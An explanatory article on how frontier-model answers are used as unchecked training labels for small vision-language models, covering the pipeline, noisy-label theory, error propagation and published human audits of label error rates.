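# Training small vision models on unchecked answers from a frontier model: how reliable the labels are and how errors spread

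## How a frontier model's answers become training data

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input, such as a photograph of a leaf and a question about it, and answers in text. Many such models follow the design of LLaVA, an open model described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical vectors, and a small connecting layer converts each vector into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and question as one sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

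Once these parts are connected, the model still needs visual instruction tuning to answer questions well. This is further training on images paired with instructions or questions and the desired answers. It takes thousands of these examples, often hundreds of thousands. People supplied the questions for some older datasets. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introductory text, describes one called VizWiz, for which blind and low-vision people photographed something with a phone and asked about it aloud. Liu and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write both the questions and the answers.

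The stronger model is the teacher, and the smaller model that trains on its answers is the student. A synthetic label is a model's answer that is treated as correct during training, often without anyone checking it.

### Why builders buy the answers

The teacher is often a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at the time, and its developer charges for each request. In *FineGen*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) paid about $100 to have a commercial model, Qwen3.5-Plus, write and check descriptions for some 10,000 images, or about a cent per image. They estimate that the same work by hand would cost $0.50 to $1.00 and take two to three minutes per image. At that speed, the full set would take between 330 and 500 hours. The estimate implies pay of very roughly $10 to $30 an hour, so labels from a specialist such as an eye surgeon would cost more.

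In specialist fields, the shortage of experts probably matters more than their price. Jena and Arjunan (2026), in *BananaVLM*, built a model for banana diseases because agronomists are expensive and scarce, so farmers in many regions wait days or weeks for a diagnosis. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OphIn-500K*, describe the same gap in ophthalmology, where one earlier model had only 38,000 training conversations. *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) says that expert annotation ensures quality but is costly and hard to scale. It also warns that the teacher's own knowledge of the field limits the quality of the data it generates.

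One reason to train a student model instead of using the frontier model directly is that small models take little compute to train and run. *ALLaVA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a model with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) can be trained on a million examples in under seven hours with eight data-centre GPUs, and that a compressed version fits on a phone with 8 GB of memory. Another reason is that a frontier model can be poor at a narrow task. On nine-way classification of banana leaves, Jena and Arjunan's 7-billion-parameter student reached 92% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 42%.

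### One leaf through the pipeline

Suppose a team wants a small vision model that tomato growers can run on their phones. One of the team's photographs shows a leaf with round brown spots, each with concentric rings inside it and yellowed tissue around it. There are no insects in the picture.

**Choosing images.** The team first chooses the images for the dataset. For ALLaVA, Chen and colleagues took 469,000 from LAION, a collection crawled from web pages, after removing duplicates and poor-quality files. They took about 195,000 more from Vision-FLAN, an existing set of visual tasks. Teams building specialist models tend to start from a public collection that already has disease labels. The choice of images determines how often each subject appears in the student's training data. Of Jena and Arjunan's 9,018 images, 2,791 show Yellow & Black Sigatoka and only 399 show Bract Mosaic Virus.

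**Prompting the teacher.** The team then sends each image, or a description of it, to the teacher with written instructions. These can be very short. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) used little more than a request for "a numbered list of interesting visual questions about the image", with answers. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used model with image input, describe the image in detail, write five complex questions, pick one at random and answer it from the image alone. They put the description first because they expected the extra context to reduce made-up details in the answer. The prompts for *Xuanwu* (2026), a content-moderation model whose developers used labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, were often longer than 800 tokens.

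The frontier model replies in text, which a script must split into question-answer pairs. Dataset builders make this easier by specifying the format in the prompt. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) prompts the model for one multiple-choice question in JSON, a plain-text format with named fields. The reply must contain the question, four options and the letter of the correct option. A script can reject a reply that lacks a field or gives the letter E, but it can't check whether an answer of B is correct.

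For the tomato leaf, say the script recovers three pairs:

| Question | Teacher's answer | In the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| What do the spots look like? | Brown and round, with concentric rings. | Correct |
| Is anything else visible on the leaf? | Yes, a small green caterpillar near the stem. | There is no caterpillar |
| Are there rings inside the spots? | No, the spots are an even brown. | The rings are plain to see |

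The last two answers are label errors, synthetic labels that the image or the facts contradict. The caterpillar answer is also a hallucination, a statement about something that is not in the image. The answer about the rings denies something that is in the image, and it contradicts the teacher's first answer. A program could detect this contradiction by comparing the three answers, without access to the photograph, but it could not tell which answer was wrong. It could not detect the caterpillar error this way because neither of the other answers contradicts it.

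The definition includes "or the facts" because many specialist answers contain information that the picture doesn't show. If the teacher had recommended a fungicide that does nothing against this disease, examining the leaf would not reveal the mistake.

It is harder to tell whether an error is random or systematic, because the teacher's answer can be worded identically in both cases. Telling them apart requires comparing many examples. A random error can't be predicted from the image and question, while a systematic error recurs on the same kind of image or question. If the teacher mentions a nonexistent caterpillar on one leaf in five hundred, and those leaves and questions have nothing in common, the errors are random. If it does so whenever a leaf has ragged holes, or whenever the question hints that there is more to find, the error is systematic.

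**Fine-tuning the student.** The builder now fine-tunes the student on all three pairs. Fine-tuning means further training a network that has already learned a good deal, usually by adjusting only part of it. Liu and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed throughout. They first trained the connecting layer alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained that layer and the language model together on the pairs from GPT-4. Jena and Arjunan used LoRA, which freezes each large weight matrix in the language model's attention layers and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a typical matrix, this cuts the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to 524,000.

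### The loss that training minimises

Whatever the method, training needs a number that measures how far the student is from the desired answer. The standard choice is the negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. Write $X_v$ for the image, $X_q$ for the question, and $x_1, \dots, x_L$ for the tokens of the teacher's answer. For a single question the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

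where $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained. At each position the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the image, the question and the answer so far. The loss is small when the teacher's token gets a high probability and large when it gets a low one. Training nudges the weights to bring the sum down. Only answer tokens count; the student does not have to predict the question.

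The formula does not account for whether an answer is true. The $x_i$ are whatever the parser extracted, so "a small green caterpillar" enters the sum in the same way as "concentric rings".

A wrong answer can affect the student more than a correct one. If the student already recognizes the rings and, on the third question, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1, a correct label of "Yes" would produce a loss of about 0.11 on that token, while the teacher's "No" produces a loss of 2.30. The size of the gradient on the label token's score is one minus the token's probability, which is 0.9 for the false label and 0.1 for the correct one. A false label therefore has a larger effect when the student is more confident in the right answer. The first pair still trains the student to describe the rings, and no step in ordinary fine-tuning compares the two pairs.

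### What the teacher has to work with

Datasets differ a great deal in what the teacher receives before it answers, and this affects which mistakes it is likely to make.

A text-only version of GPT-4 generated LLaVA-Instruct-158K, the 2023 dataset used to train LLaVA. Because the model couldn't take images, Liu and colleagues replaced each photograph with captions and bounding boxes, the coordinates of rectangles around labelled objects. For one picture, GPT-4 received five captions about people loading luggage into a vehicle in an underground car park, plus the positions of objects including a person, a backpack and a suitcase. Liu and colleagues instructed it to write as though an assistant were looking at the photograph. GPT-4 produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that call for reasoning. Apart from the existing captions and boxes, humans contributed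 only a few worked examples for the prompts.

A text-only teacher can't learn about rings from a caption such as "tomato leaf with brown spots", so it must either avoid the subject or make something up. *To See is to Believe* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) includes pairs from LLaVA's data that are wrong in this way about fine-grained details such as colour and location.

The LVIS-Instruct4V dataset contains 110,000 conversations and 110,000 descriptions that GPT-4V wrote from 110,000 photographs and their box annotations. LLaVA's teacher, by contrast, had not seen the images. Replacing LLaVA's data with the new conversations raised a 13-billion-parameter student's score from 70.7 to 76.7 on LLaVA's own benchmark of open-ended questions and from 35.4 to 40.2 on MM-Vet, a broader test. The replacement also changed the style and number of the training pairs, so the teacher's access to the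 images may not explain the whole gain. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not there, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 85.9 to 85.3 and a 7-billion-parameter student's fell from 85.9 to 84.0. These drops are small, but they suggest that a teacher that sees the image can supply richer detail without stopping its student from inventing objects.

ALLaVA scaled the approach up to 1.3 million samples in 2024, about half captions and half question-answer pairs, intended for training small student models. Chen and colleagues kept the existing questions for the Vision-FLAN images but replaced the human answers, which they found short and uninformative, with longer ones from GPT-4V. They concede that the new answers "are not completely accurate".

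The teacher models used in both are now outdated, but the text-only method is still used, sometimes by choice. In *MedLVR*, Xi, Hu and colleagues (2026) had MedGemma-1.5, an open medical model, write 505,554 question-answer pairs about medical images without seeing them. It worked from experts' diagnostic labels and a database of medical knowledge, because they wanted the answers to rest on those sources and not on a model's account of what it saw. Dong and colleagues got their text from the narration of ophthalmology videos. One language model separated remarks about visible features from general background, and others turned the result into 536,132 training examples.

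A third approach, common in specialist work, is to give the teacher a human label and have it elaborate. *Agro-Consensus* (Gupta, Desai and Greer, 2025) describes a setup close to the tomato team's. The researchers took 4,800 leaf photographs from PlantVillage, a public collection that covers 14 crops, and gave each one's disease label to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's frontier model. They prompted it to act as a plant pathologist, analyse the image and write a five-line report with the diagnosis, symptoms, a short analysis, fungicides and prevention. They then trained PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 4,000 of the reports. One report, on a tomato leaf with early blight, rates the infection as moderate to severe and names three fungicides. The human label supports only the words "tomato early blight" in that report. Gupta and colleagues call the reports "ground truth" and describe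 no human review of them. *MedSIGHT* (2026) used richer human input. GPT-5-mini wrote conversations about 12,000 medical images from annotations that included outlines and descriptions of the relevant regions.

A frontier model that would fail a task on its own can still serve as the teacher if it is given the correct labels. GPT-4.1 was only 29.6% accurate at grading concrete aggregate into nine classes, so *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs* (2026) gave it the correct class and had it explain why that class was right. Explanations written this way can still be false, even though the labels are correct.

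Projects vary widely in how much of the elaboration a person then reads. Jena and Arjunan put the disease label into their prompts and generated about 80,000 pairs with two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Mistral-7B. Agricultural experts reviewed a random subset. In *AgriChain*, Mahmood, Yu and Anwer (2026) had GPT-4o draft an explanation for each of about 11,000 leaf images, and a professional agricultural engineer verified the drafts. At two minutes per draft, that check would take about 370 hours, and the same check on ALLaVA's 1.3 million samples would take more than 43,000 hours.

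## What theory predicts when the teacher is sometimes wrong

Suppose the tomato team asks the teacher whether each photograph shows an insect on the leaf. On leaves without one, the teacher answers "yes" by mistake at random, with probability $e$. Out of $n$ labels on such leaves, about $(1-e)n$ are right. As long as $e$ is below one half, most of the labels are likely to be right, and this becomes more certain as $n$ grows. With eleven labels and $e = 0.1$, the wrong answer gets the majority about three times in 10,000.

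The student doesn't count votes, but its loss has the same effect. If it gives "no" a probability of $q$, its average loss on these leaves is

$$-(1-e)\log q - e\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 1-e$. With enough data the student gives "no" a probability of 0.9. If it then always answers with its more probable option, it is right every time, although only 90% of its labels were. It never finds out which labels were wrong. All that matters is that it can't predict them.

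### The price of random errors

Random errors still increase the number of labels needed. Suppose, in a harder case, that a slight majority of blurred leaves carry an insect, and write yes as +1 and no as −1. If the true answers average $m$, flipping a random fraction $e$ of them shrinks that average to $(1-e)m - em = (1-2e)m$, while the scatter of the individual labels stays about the same. The uncertainty in an average of $n$ labels falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so distinguishing the smaller average from zero takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. Equivalently, $n$ noisy labels carry about as much information as $n(1-2e)^2$ clean ones. Ten thousand noisy labels are therefore equivalent to about 6,400 clean ones at $e = 0.1$, 1,600 at 0.3 and only 400 at 0.4. This rule applies to close calls; on easy questions, a handful of labels is enough, whether clean or noisy.

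For questions with several options, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, define a quantity they call relative signal strength. At each input, it compares the lead of the top answer over a rival in the noisy labels with the same lead in the clean answers, and takes the rival for which this ratio is smallest. Call it $\kappa$. For random yes/no flips it equals $1-2e$. For $K$ options with the errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, it works out to

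$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}.$$

The number of labels needed again grows as $1/\kappa^2$. With four options and a 10% error rate spread evenly over the wrong ones, $\kappa$ is 0.87, and ten thousand labels are worth about 7,500 correct ones. Even if 70% of the labels were wrong, the right option would still be the most common label, at 30% against 23% for each wrong option, though ten thousand labels would then be worth only about 44. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, because a leaf disease tends to have one or two lookalikes. If every error goes to the same wrong option, the limit on the error rate is again one half.

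The error rate can also depend on the true answer. Suppose the teacher overlooks 40% of real insects and invents one on 2% of clean leaves. A student trained on its labels will answer "yes" only where the true probability of an insect is above 83%, which is $(0.5-0.02)/(1-0.40-0.02)$. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derives this shifted threshold and shows how to correct it by giving mistakes on "yes" labels more weight in the loss (here 0.69, against 0.31 for "no" labels). The guarantee requires that label errors are independent, that their rates depend only on the true answer, and that the two rates add up to less than 1, and it weakens as the sum approaches 1. The proofs also assume the rates are known, but a team won't know them unless people have checked a sample of its labels.

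### Errors that follow the image

The teacher's errors may also depend on the picture. Suppose the teacher wrongly answers "yes" on 1,000 of 10,000 photographs, none of which contains an insect. The table shows three ways those errors could be distributed, and what a student would do in each case with unlimited data of the same kind, provided it can recognise the leaves in question.

| Where the teacher errs | Error rate there | Labels wrong overall | Student's top answer wrong | Student's sampled answer wrong |
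|---|---|---|---|---|
| On any leaf, at random | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| On the quarter of leaves in poor light | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| On the eighth of leaves with ragged holes | 80% | 10% | 12.5% | 10% |

On leaves with ragged holes, most of the teacher's labels give the same wrong answer. The student learns to give that answer for all 1,250 leaves, including the 250 that the teacher labeled correctly, so it is less accurate on these leaves than its labels are. More data makes this outcome more likely. The correct answer has about a 1% chance of being the majority among eleven labels from ragged leaves, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance among 101.

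Poor light also causes systematic errors, but with enough data the student overcomes them, because the teacher is still right more often than not. On poorly lit leaves $\kappa$ is 0.2, so 2,500 labels are worth only about 100 correct ones. A team with a small dataset could easily fail there, even though the theory predicts success in the limit. The overall error rate, which a dataset's builders are most likely to report, is the same in all three rows.

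Zhu and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of inputs on which the signal strength is too low. For a yes/no question, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an error less than about $\varepsilon/2$ above the best achievable. Ordinary training, which ignores the noise, stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable error, plus a term that shrinks with more data. For the ragged leaves these limits are 6.25% and 12.5%. Reaching the lower limit would require knowing which leaves have unreliable labels and guessing at random on them. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) gives a similar lower bound, proportional to the noise level. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal, but this holds only in comparison with methods that have no other source of information, such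 as a few hundred expert labels on ragged leaves.

The student copies the teacher's mistake on leaves with ragged holes only if it can recognise those leaves. If its image encoder can't tell ragged holes from other damage, it pools those leaves with the rest, where "no" labels outnumber "yes" labels nine to one, and gets them right. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for students that are linear in their labels and trained on squared error. Such a student inherits the part of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. One of their examples compares two cases in which the teachers' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

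They also show that unlabelled data isn't enough to determine which case applies. They construct two situations with identical inputs and teacher answers, where training on the teacher's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. Any procedure that uses no clean labels makes the wrong decision at least half the time in one of the two. Even a team that studies its synthetic labels carefully therefore needs some answers from another source to know how the teacher's errors will affect its student. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning a neural network, but there is no obvious reason a more complicated student would supply the missing information.

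### Sampling brings the errors back

The last column of the table is 10% in every row. A student trained on labels with random errors gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, so if it samples its answers at those probabilities, it will be wrong 10% of the time, like the teacher. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *Transcendence* that a model that perfectly imitates a pool of experts and samples at its learned probabilities can't beat the best of them on average.

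Lowering the temperature remedies this. A temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a value below 1 makes the most likely option even more likely. At 0.5, a 90/10 split becomes roughly 99/1. On the ragged leaves, though, the same setting strengthens the student's error, turning its 80/20 split in favour of the imaginary insect into 94/6.

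Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training 50-million-parameter models on chess games. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data. Their proofs assume a finite set of outputs, unlimited data and experts who each cover all possible inputs. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated. Chess players in a large group make different blunders, which cancel out. A single frontier teacher can provide that variety only if its errors vary from one answer to the next.

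### When the teacher always makes the same mistake

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) object in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that randomly flipped labels are the wrong way to describe a teacher model's errors. A teacher that always picks its most probable answer gives the same image the same label every time, so there is no noise process, and some images simply have the wrong label.

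A student can still correct such a teacher, through neighbouring examples. If a wrongly labelled leaf resembles many correctly labelled ones, and the student gives similar leaves the same answer, then it can't reproduce the error without also getting the neighbours wrong. Lang and colleagues measure this with an expansion constant $c$. Take any sizeable set of correctly labelled inputs, making up a share $s$ of all the correctly labelled ones. Its neighbours must include more than $cs$ of the wrongly labelled ones. Within each class, the bound is then

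$$\text{student error} \le \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,u + d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate, $d$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher's labels, and $u$ is the share of inputs on which the student's answer changes between neighbours. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $c = 0.9$, $u = 0$ and $d = 0.1$, the student's error is at most 6.5%, below the teacher's 10%. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be under one half in every class, and the student must both fit the labels fairly well and treat neighbours alike. The ragged leaves would fail the expansion condition if they mostly resemble each other, because the correct labels elsewhere then have no wrongly labelled neighbours to pull along.

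In their experiment on film reviews, the teacher was a crude rule that counted the words "incredible" and "horrible", and the student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text encoder. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student's error reached 35%. The measured expansion was also lower for positive reviews, at 0.50 compared with 0.85 for negative ones. The result also depends on the choice of student, since one given only word counts could put all its weight on the two words and copy the rule exactly.

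When a teacher's errors are consistent, adding more labels can eventually hurt the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a student that are linear regressions of the same size. The teacher learns from noisy examples, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on new inputs. The student beats the teacher only within certain ranges of the number of predictions it sees. With too few it misses the pattern, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's mistakes. More labels always helped in the yes/no case because the noise was fresh on every label. Here the noise entered the teacher's weights once, during training, so each further prediction reveals more of the same error. The paper cites large experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which extra teacher-labelled examples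 eventually erased the student's advantage.

Other recent work agrees that the student needs some limit that holds back the errors more than the truth:

- A student trained for fewer steps can filter out part of its teacher's noise, according to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026).
- In the small image networks that Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse, label correction happens early in training when data is plentiful, and training for too long can undo it.
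- With a penalty on large weights, a student can learn at the best possible rate even if its teacher doesn't improve with more data, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, prove.
- The most favourable result comes from Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, where the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. They also find conditions with no improvement at all.

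Most of this work studies strong students learning from weak teachers, the reverse of a small vision model learning from a frontier model. It shows that a student can correct some of its teacher's errors, but gives little indication of how much correction to expect from a tomato-leaf model.

### How the teacher's uncertainty reaches the student

Most teachers do sample their answers, so an error can have a fresh part and a fixed part at once. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, separate them for linear regression. The student's expected squared error is

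$$B + \sigma_T^2 V + \sigma_\eta^2.$$

Here $B$ is the squared gap between the teacher's average prediction and the true pattern, $\sigma_T^2$ is the random variation in the teacher's answers, and $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the noise in the test answers. The factor $V$ shrinks as the training set grows. Averaging $k$ teacher answers for each input divides the middle term by $k$, but neither this nor a larger training set changes $B$.

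The same holds for yes/no answers. A majority vote over five independent draws would cut a random 10% error rate to about 0.9%, but it would raise the 80% error rate on ragged leaves to 94%. Both figures assume the draws are independent, and repeated answers about one photograph may well not be.

Cui and Pei also found that students trained on a single sampled answer per question gave less varied answers than the teacher. This is compatible with the earlier result that a student learns the 90/10 split, because that result relied on pooling many similar leaves. Each photograph comes with only one answer and no sign of how close the teacher was to giving another. A student that fits the examples one by one can become confident in an answer that the teacher would have given only 60% of the time.

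In the language-model tests, GPT-2 was the teacher and the students were copies of the smaller DistilGPT2, trained to answer biomedical questions. Training on five sampled answers per question instead of one modestly raised the average similarity to the reference answers, from 0.319 to 0.353, where 1 is a perfect match. These models are far weaker than any current teacher. The more durable result is the split of the error into a part that averages out and a part that doesn't, though the exact formula holds only for linear models.

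### Students that become teachers

A team may later use its student to label new photographs. If the student labels each photograph with its top answer, the false answer on ragged leaves goes from 80% of the labels to 100% after one round, which removes the correct labels that might have revealed the problem. If the student samples its answers, the error rate stays at 80% on average but drifts from one finite dataset to the next. Researchers call the decline that can follow from training on model output "model collapse."

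Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask when selecting among synthetic labels prevents it. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the labels are wrong, and a verifier keeps correct ones with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Correct labels are in the majority after selection if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which gives a breakdown point of

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}.$$

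If the share of wrong labels is below a limit $p_\star$, the student in the theoretical model becomes perfectly accurate, and above that limit it becomes perfectly wrong. Without verification, $p_\star$ is one half. A verifier that is more likely to keep correct labels than wrong ones raises the limit, even if it makes many mistakes.

The theorem covers two balanced classes, a linear student and unlimited data. It also assumes that any two examples of the same class are about equally similar, so it does not account for a recognisable subgroup like the ragged leaves. A dataset could be well below the breakdown point overall but still well above it on one kind of image.

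The experiments by Feng and colleagues explain why they think verification is necessary and not just useful. They trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, then had it label up to 10 million new matrices. Without verification, a fresh network trained on those labels did worse than the one that made them. Perfect verification nearly doubled accuracy. In another test, the labelling network was right about two-thirds of the time, within a 2% tolerance. A network that already scored 93% fell to 75.6% after fine-tuning on a million of the labelling network's unverified answers. This is a risk for any student that starts out better than its teacher at some part of the task. Feng and colleagues argue that the errors in such labels are systematic rather than random, which is why adding more labels didn't correct them.

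### Where long answers break the assumptions

Almost all of this theory covers answers that are a choice among a few options or a single number. Visual instruction data is mostly sentences, and the most frequent sentence can be wrong even when the teacher is usually right. Suppose the teacher describes a leaf correctly 90% of the time, in ten different wordings with a 9% chance each, and incorrectly 10% of the time, always in the same words. The most probable single answer is then the wrong one. Lowering the student's temperature helps only if the correct wordings share their opening tokens, because the student generates one token at a time instead of choosing among whole answers.

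Long answers also contain many claims. If each of twenty claims has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of answers contain at least one error, so the error rate depends on whether one counts claims or answers. The errors are probably not independent, though, because one false claim can lead to others. The student learns to predict each token given the teacher's earlier ones, and once a description mentions a caterpillar, a sentence about feeding damage is a natural continuation.

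Coverage is the other weak point. Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption of full coverage fails in chess after about the fifteenth move, because nearly every position from then on is new. With photographs and free-form questions, nearly every input is new from the start. Any averaging therefore depends on which images and questions the student treats as alike, and no one can tell that from the dataset. Averaging may work well for the colour of the spots, which thousands of answers mention. But if a fungicide's name appears in only a few dozen reports, all from the same teacher, there may be no correct answers for similar inputs to outweigh a wrong one.

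## How often the labels are wrong: audits by people

To find out how often a teacher's answers are wrong, people have to compare them with the images. Most datasets are too large to check in full, so builders audit a random sample and use its error rate as an estimate for the whole set. Published audits of model-written questions, answers and claims about images have found faults in about 3% to 20% or more of the items. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted as an item and as a fault.

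### What a pass rate covers

One of the most fully described audits covers *MedLVR*'s 505,554 medical pairs, which MedGemma-1.5 wrote without seeing the images. Xi and colleagues had two medical experts independently pass or fail 1,200 of these pairs on four criteria. The experts reviewed each pair together with a box marking the part of the image it concerned.

| Criterion | What the experts checked | Pass rate |
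|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | The answer fits the diagnostic label and the retrieved medical knowledge | 96.8% |
| Visual grounding | The question concerns something that the marked region supports | 95.6% |
| Fluency | The pair is well formed and unambiguous | 98.1% |
| Need for the image | General medical knowledge or the question's wording is not enough to answer it | 93.4% |
| All four | | 91.7% |

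The experts mostly agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The four failure rates add up to 16.1%, but only 8.3% of the pairs failed any criterion, so failing pairs failed nearly two criteria on average.

One of the two most common failures counted in the 8.3% was a question that a reader could answer without the image. The answer to such a question can be true, so the 8.3% is not a rate of false answers, but the pair does little to train the student model to use the image. In a separate test on 10,000 pairs, the model that Xi and colleagues later trained answered 28.4% correctly from the question alone and 60.3% with the image. The other common failure was a medical association from the database that did not apply to the image.

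The 3.2% that failed on factual correctness is closer to the label error rate, but it is probably too low because the experts judged this criterion against the diagnostic label and the database. If MedGemma-1.5 wrote that a tumour is round because tumours of that type usually are, the answer would fit the diagnostic label even if the tumour in the scan were irregular. The visual grounding criterion might not catch the mistake either, since it concerns the subject of the question. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that questions about exact size, side of the body or extent may not match the image.

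Their sample was also deliberately unbalanced. At least 400 of the 1,200 pairs came from four kinds of image (skin photographs, endoscopy, retinal photographs and OCT, which scans the layers of the retina) that make up only 2.5% of the dataset's 505,554 pairs. The sample's plain average could therefore differ from the average over the dataset. Any difference is small here, because the acceptance rate ranged only from 89.2% for OCT to 93.1% for CT scans, and a reweighted average would have to fall within that range.

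### Claims, pairs and images

Labels for smaller items, such as single short claims, are wrong less often. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, had GPT-5 write ten true and ten false claims about each training image and mark each one true or false. They used the claims to train a model to keep using the image during long reasoning. The prompt limited each claim to 20 words and one fact obvious from the image, and a script removed hedged or repetitive claims. People checked the claims for 250 examples and found 96.78% of the true/false marks correct. GPT checked the claims for 2,000 examples and rated 95.85% of the marks correct. These similar totals do not show that GPT would flag the same claims as a person.

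With an error rate of 3.2% per claim and twenty claims per image, 48% of images would have at least one wrong label if errors were independent. The true share is probably lower, since errors tend to cluster in the same images.

Counting errors by image, by contrast, can make the labels look less reliable. In *AgroGround* (2026), Alshehhi, Han and Anwer used an object detector to draw boxes around diseased areas and other targets in farm images, then audited 100 of the images. Every box was correct in 62 of them. The failure rate was therefore 38% per image, but it may be far lower per box, since a single missed lesion was enough to fail an image.

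Most audits of question-answer data count pairs, but one dataset can still have several error rates, depending on what counts as an error. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4V caption 5,000 everyday photographs. GPT-4 then wrote a question and answer from each caption, following a format instruction such as using only lowercase letters. In a manual check of 100 pairs, 95% agreed with the image and 83% followed the format instruction. The relevant error rate is therefore 5% for a team that needs factually correct answers and 17% for a team teaching its student model to follow instructions.

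In one of the failures that Shiono and colleagues show, the question is based on the false premise that the photograph contains two horses pulling a carriage. A student model trained on that question and its answer would learn to answer as if a false premise were true.

Some audits report only an average score, which leaves the error rate uncertain. In *MangaVQA and MangaLMM*, Baek, Egashira and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 39,837 question-answer pairs about pages of Japanese comics, using a transcript of the text on each page. Four people scored 500 of the pairs, giving 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partially correct and 1 for correct. The mean was 0.80, which Baek and colleagues take to mean that about 80% of the pairs are appropriate. That would be right if nobody had given a 0.5. If nobody had given a 0, 40% of the ratings would be 0.5, so the share of ratings below fully correct is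 between 20% and 40%.

In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), three of the researchers rated 200 samples for correctness from 1 to 3. By the same arithmetic, their mean of 2.78 implies that between 11% and 22% of the ratings were below the top score. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), a human annotator gave synthetic captions a mean score of 8.13, while GPT-4o gave them 8.68. Converting such a score into an error rate requires knowing which scores the annotator gave to false captions.

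### What experts throw out

Checking every item in a dataset could give a much firmer error rate than checking a sample, provided the builders recorded what the checkers changed. The closest case is *PathMMU* (2024), in which Sun, Wu and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions about microscope images of diseased tissue. GPT-4V received each image with its original caption, wrote a fuller description, and then wrote three questions with options, an answer and an explanation. Seven pathologists reviewed about 12,000 questions meant for validation and testing and kept 10,387, removing roughly 13%.

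The pathologists first tried to answer each question themselves. They then removed questions that a reader could answer without the image or that were unlike anything in a pathology exam. They also removed questions whose marked answer was wrong, was not the only correct one, or was not supported by the image and question. The 13% covers all of these faults, so the marked answer may have been correct for many of the removed questions.

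In other respects, the figure probably understates how often GPT-4V's questions were faulty. Some of the 12,000 came from existing classification datasets whose labels GPT-4V did not write, and those presumably failed less often. Sun and colleagues had also filtered the questions before the pathologists reviewed them. Text-only GPT-4 could correctly answer over 60% of the original questions without the image, so they had four language models guess the answers and dropped every question that at least three got right. The pathologists would probably have rejected many of the dropped questions too.

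Two groups of pathologists took 1,156 of the expert-approved questions as an exam and averaged 71.8%, so they still disagreed with many of the approved answers. Most of their misses may be due to hard questions, but some could come from wrong answers in the key, and the average does not show how many.

*VRSBench* (2024), by Li, Ding and Elhoseiny, involved an even larger check. GPT-4V wrote captions, object descriptions and question-answer pairs for 29,614 aerial and satellite images, using both the images and a list of the objects in them. Human annotators then checked every item, which took 1,004 hours and cost about $6,200. They were told to correct a faulty statement where possible and to delete it only if it was completely wrong, ambiguous or uncertain. Li and colleagues do not report how many edits the annotators made, though a log of them would have been the best available evidence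 on how often a teacher errs. They write only that most of the annotations were accurate and that "a significant number of outputs remain suboptimal".

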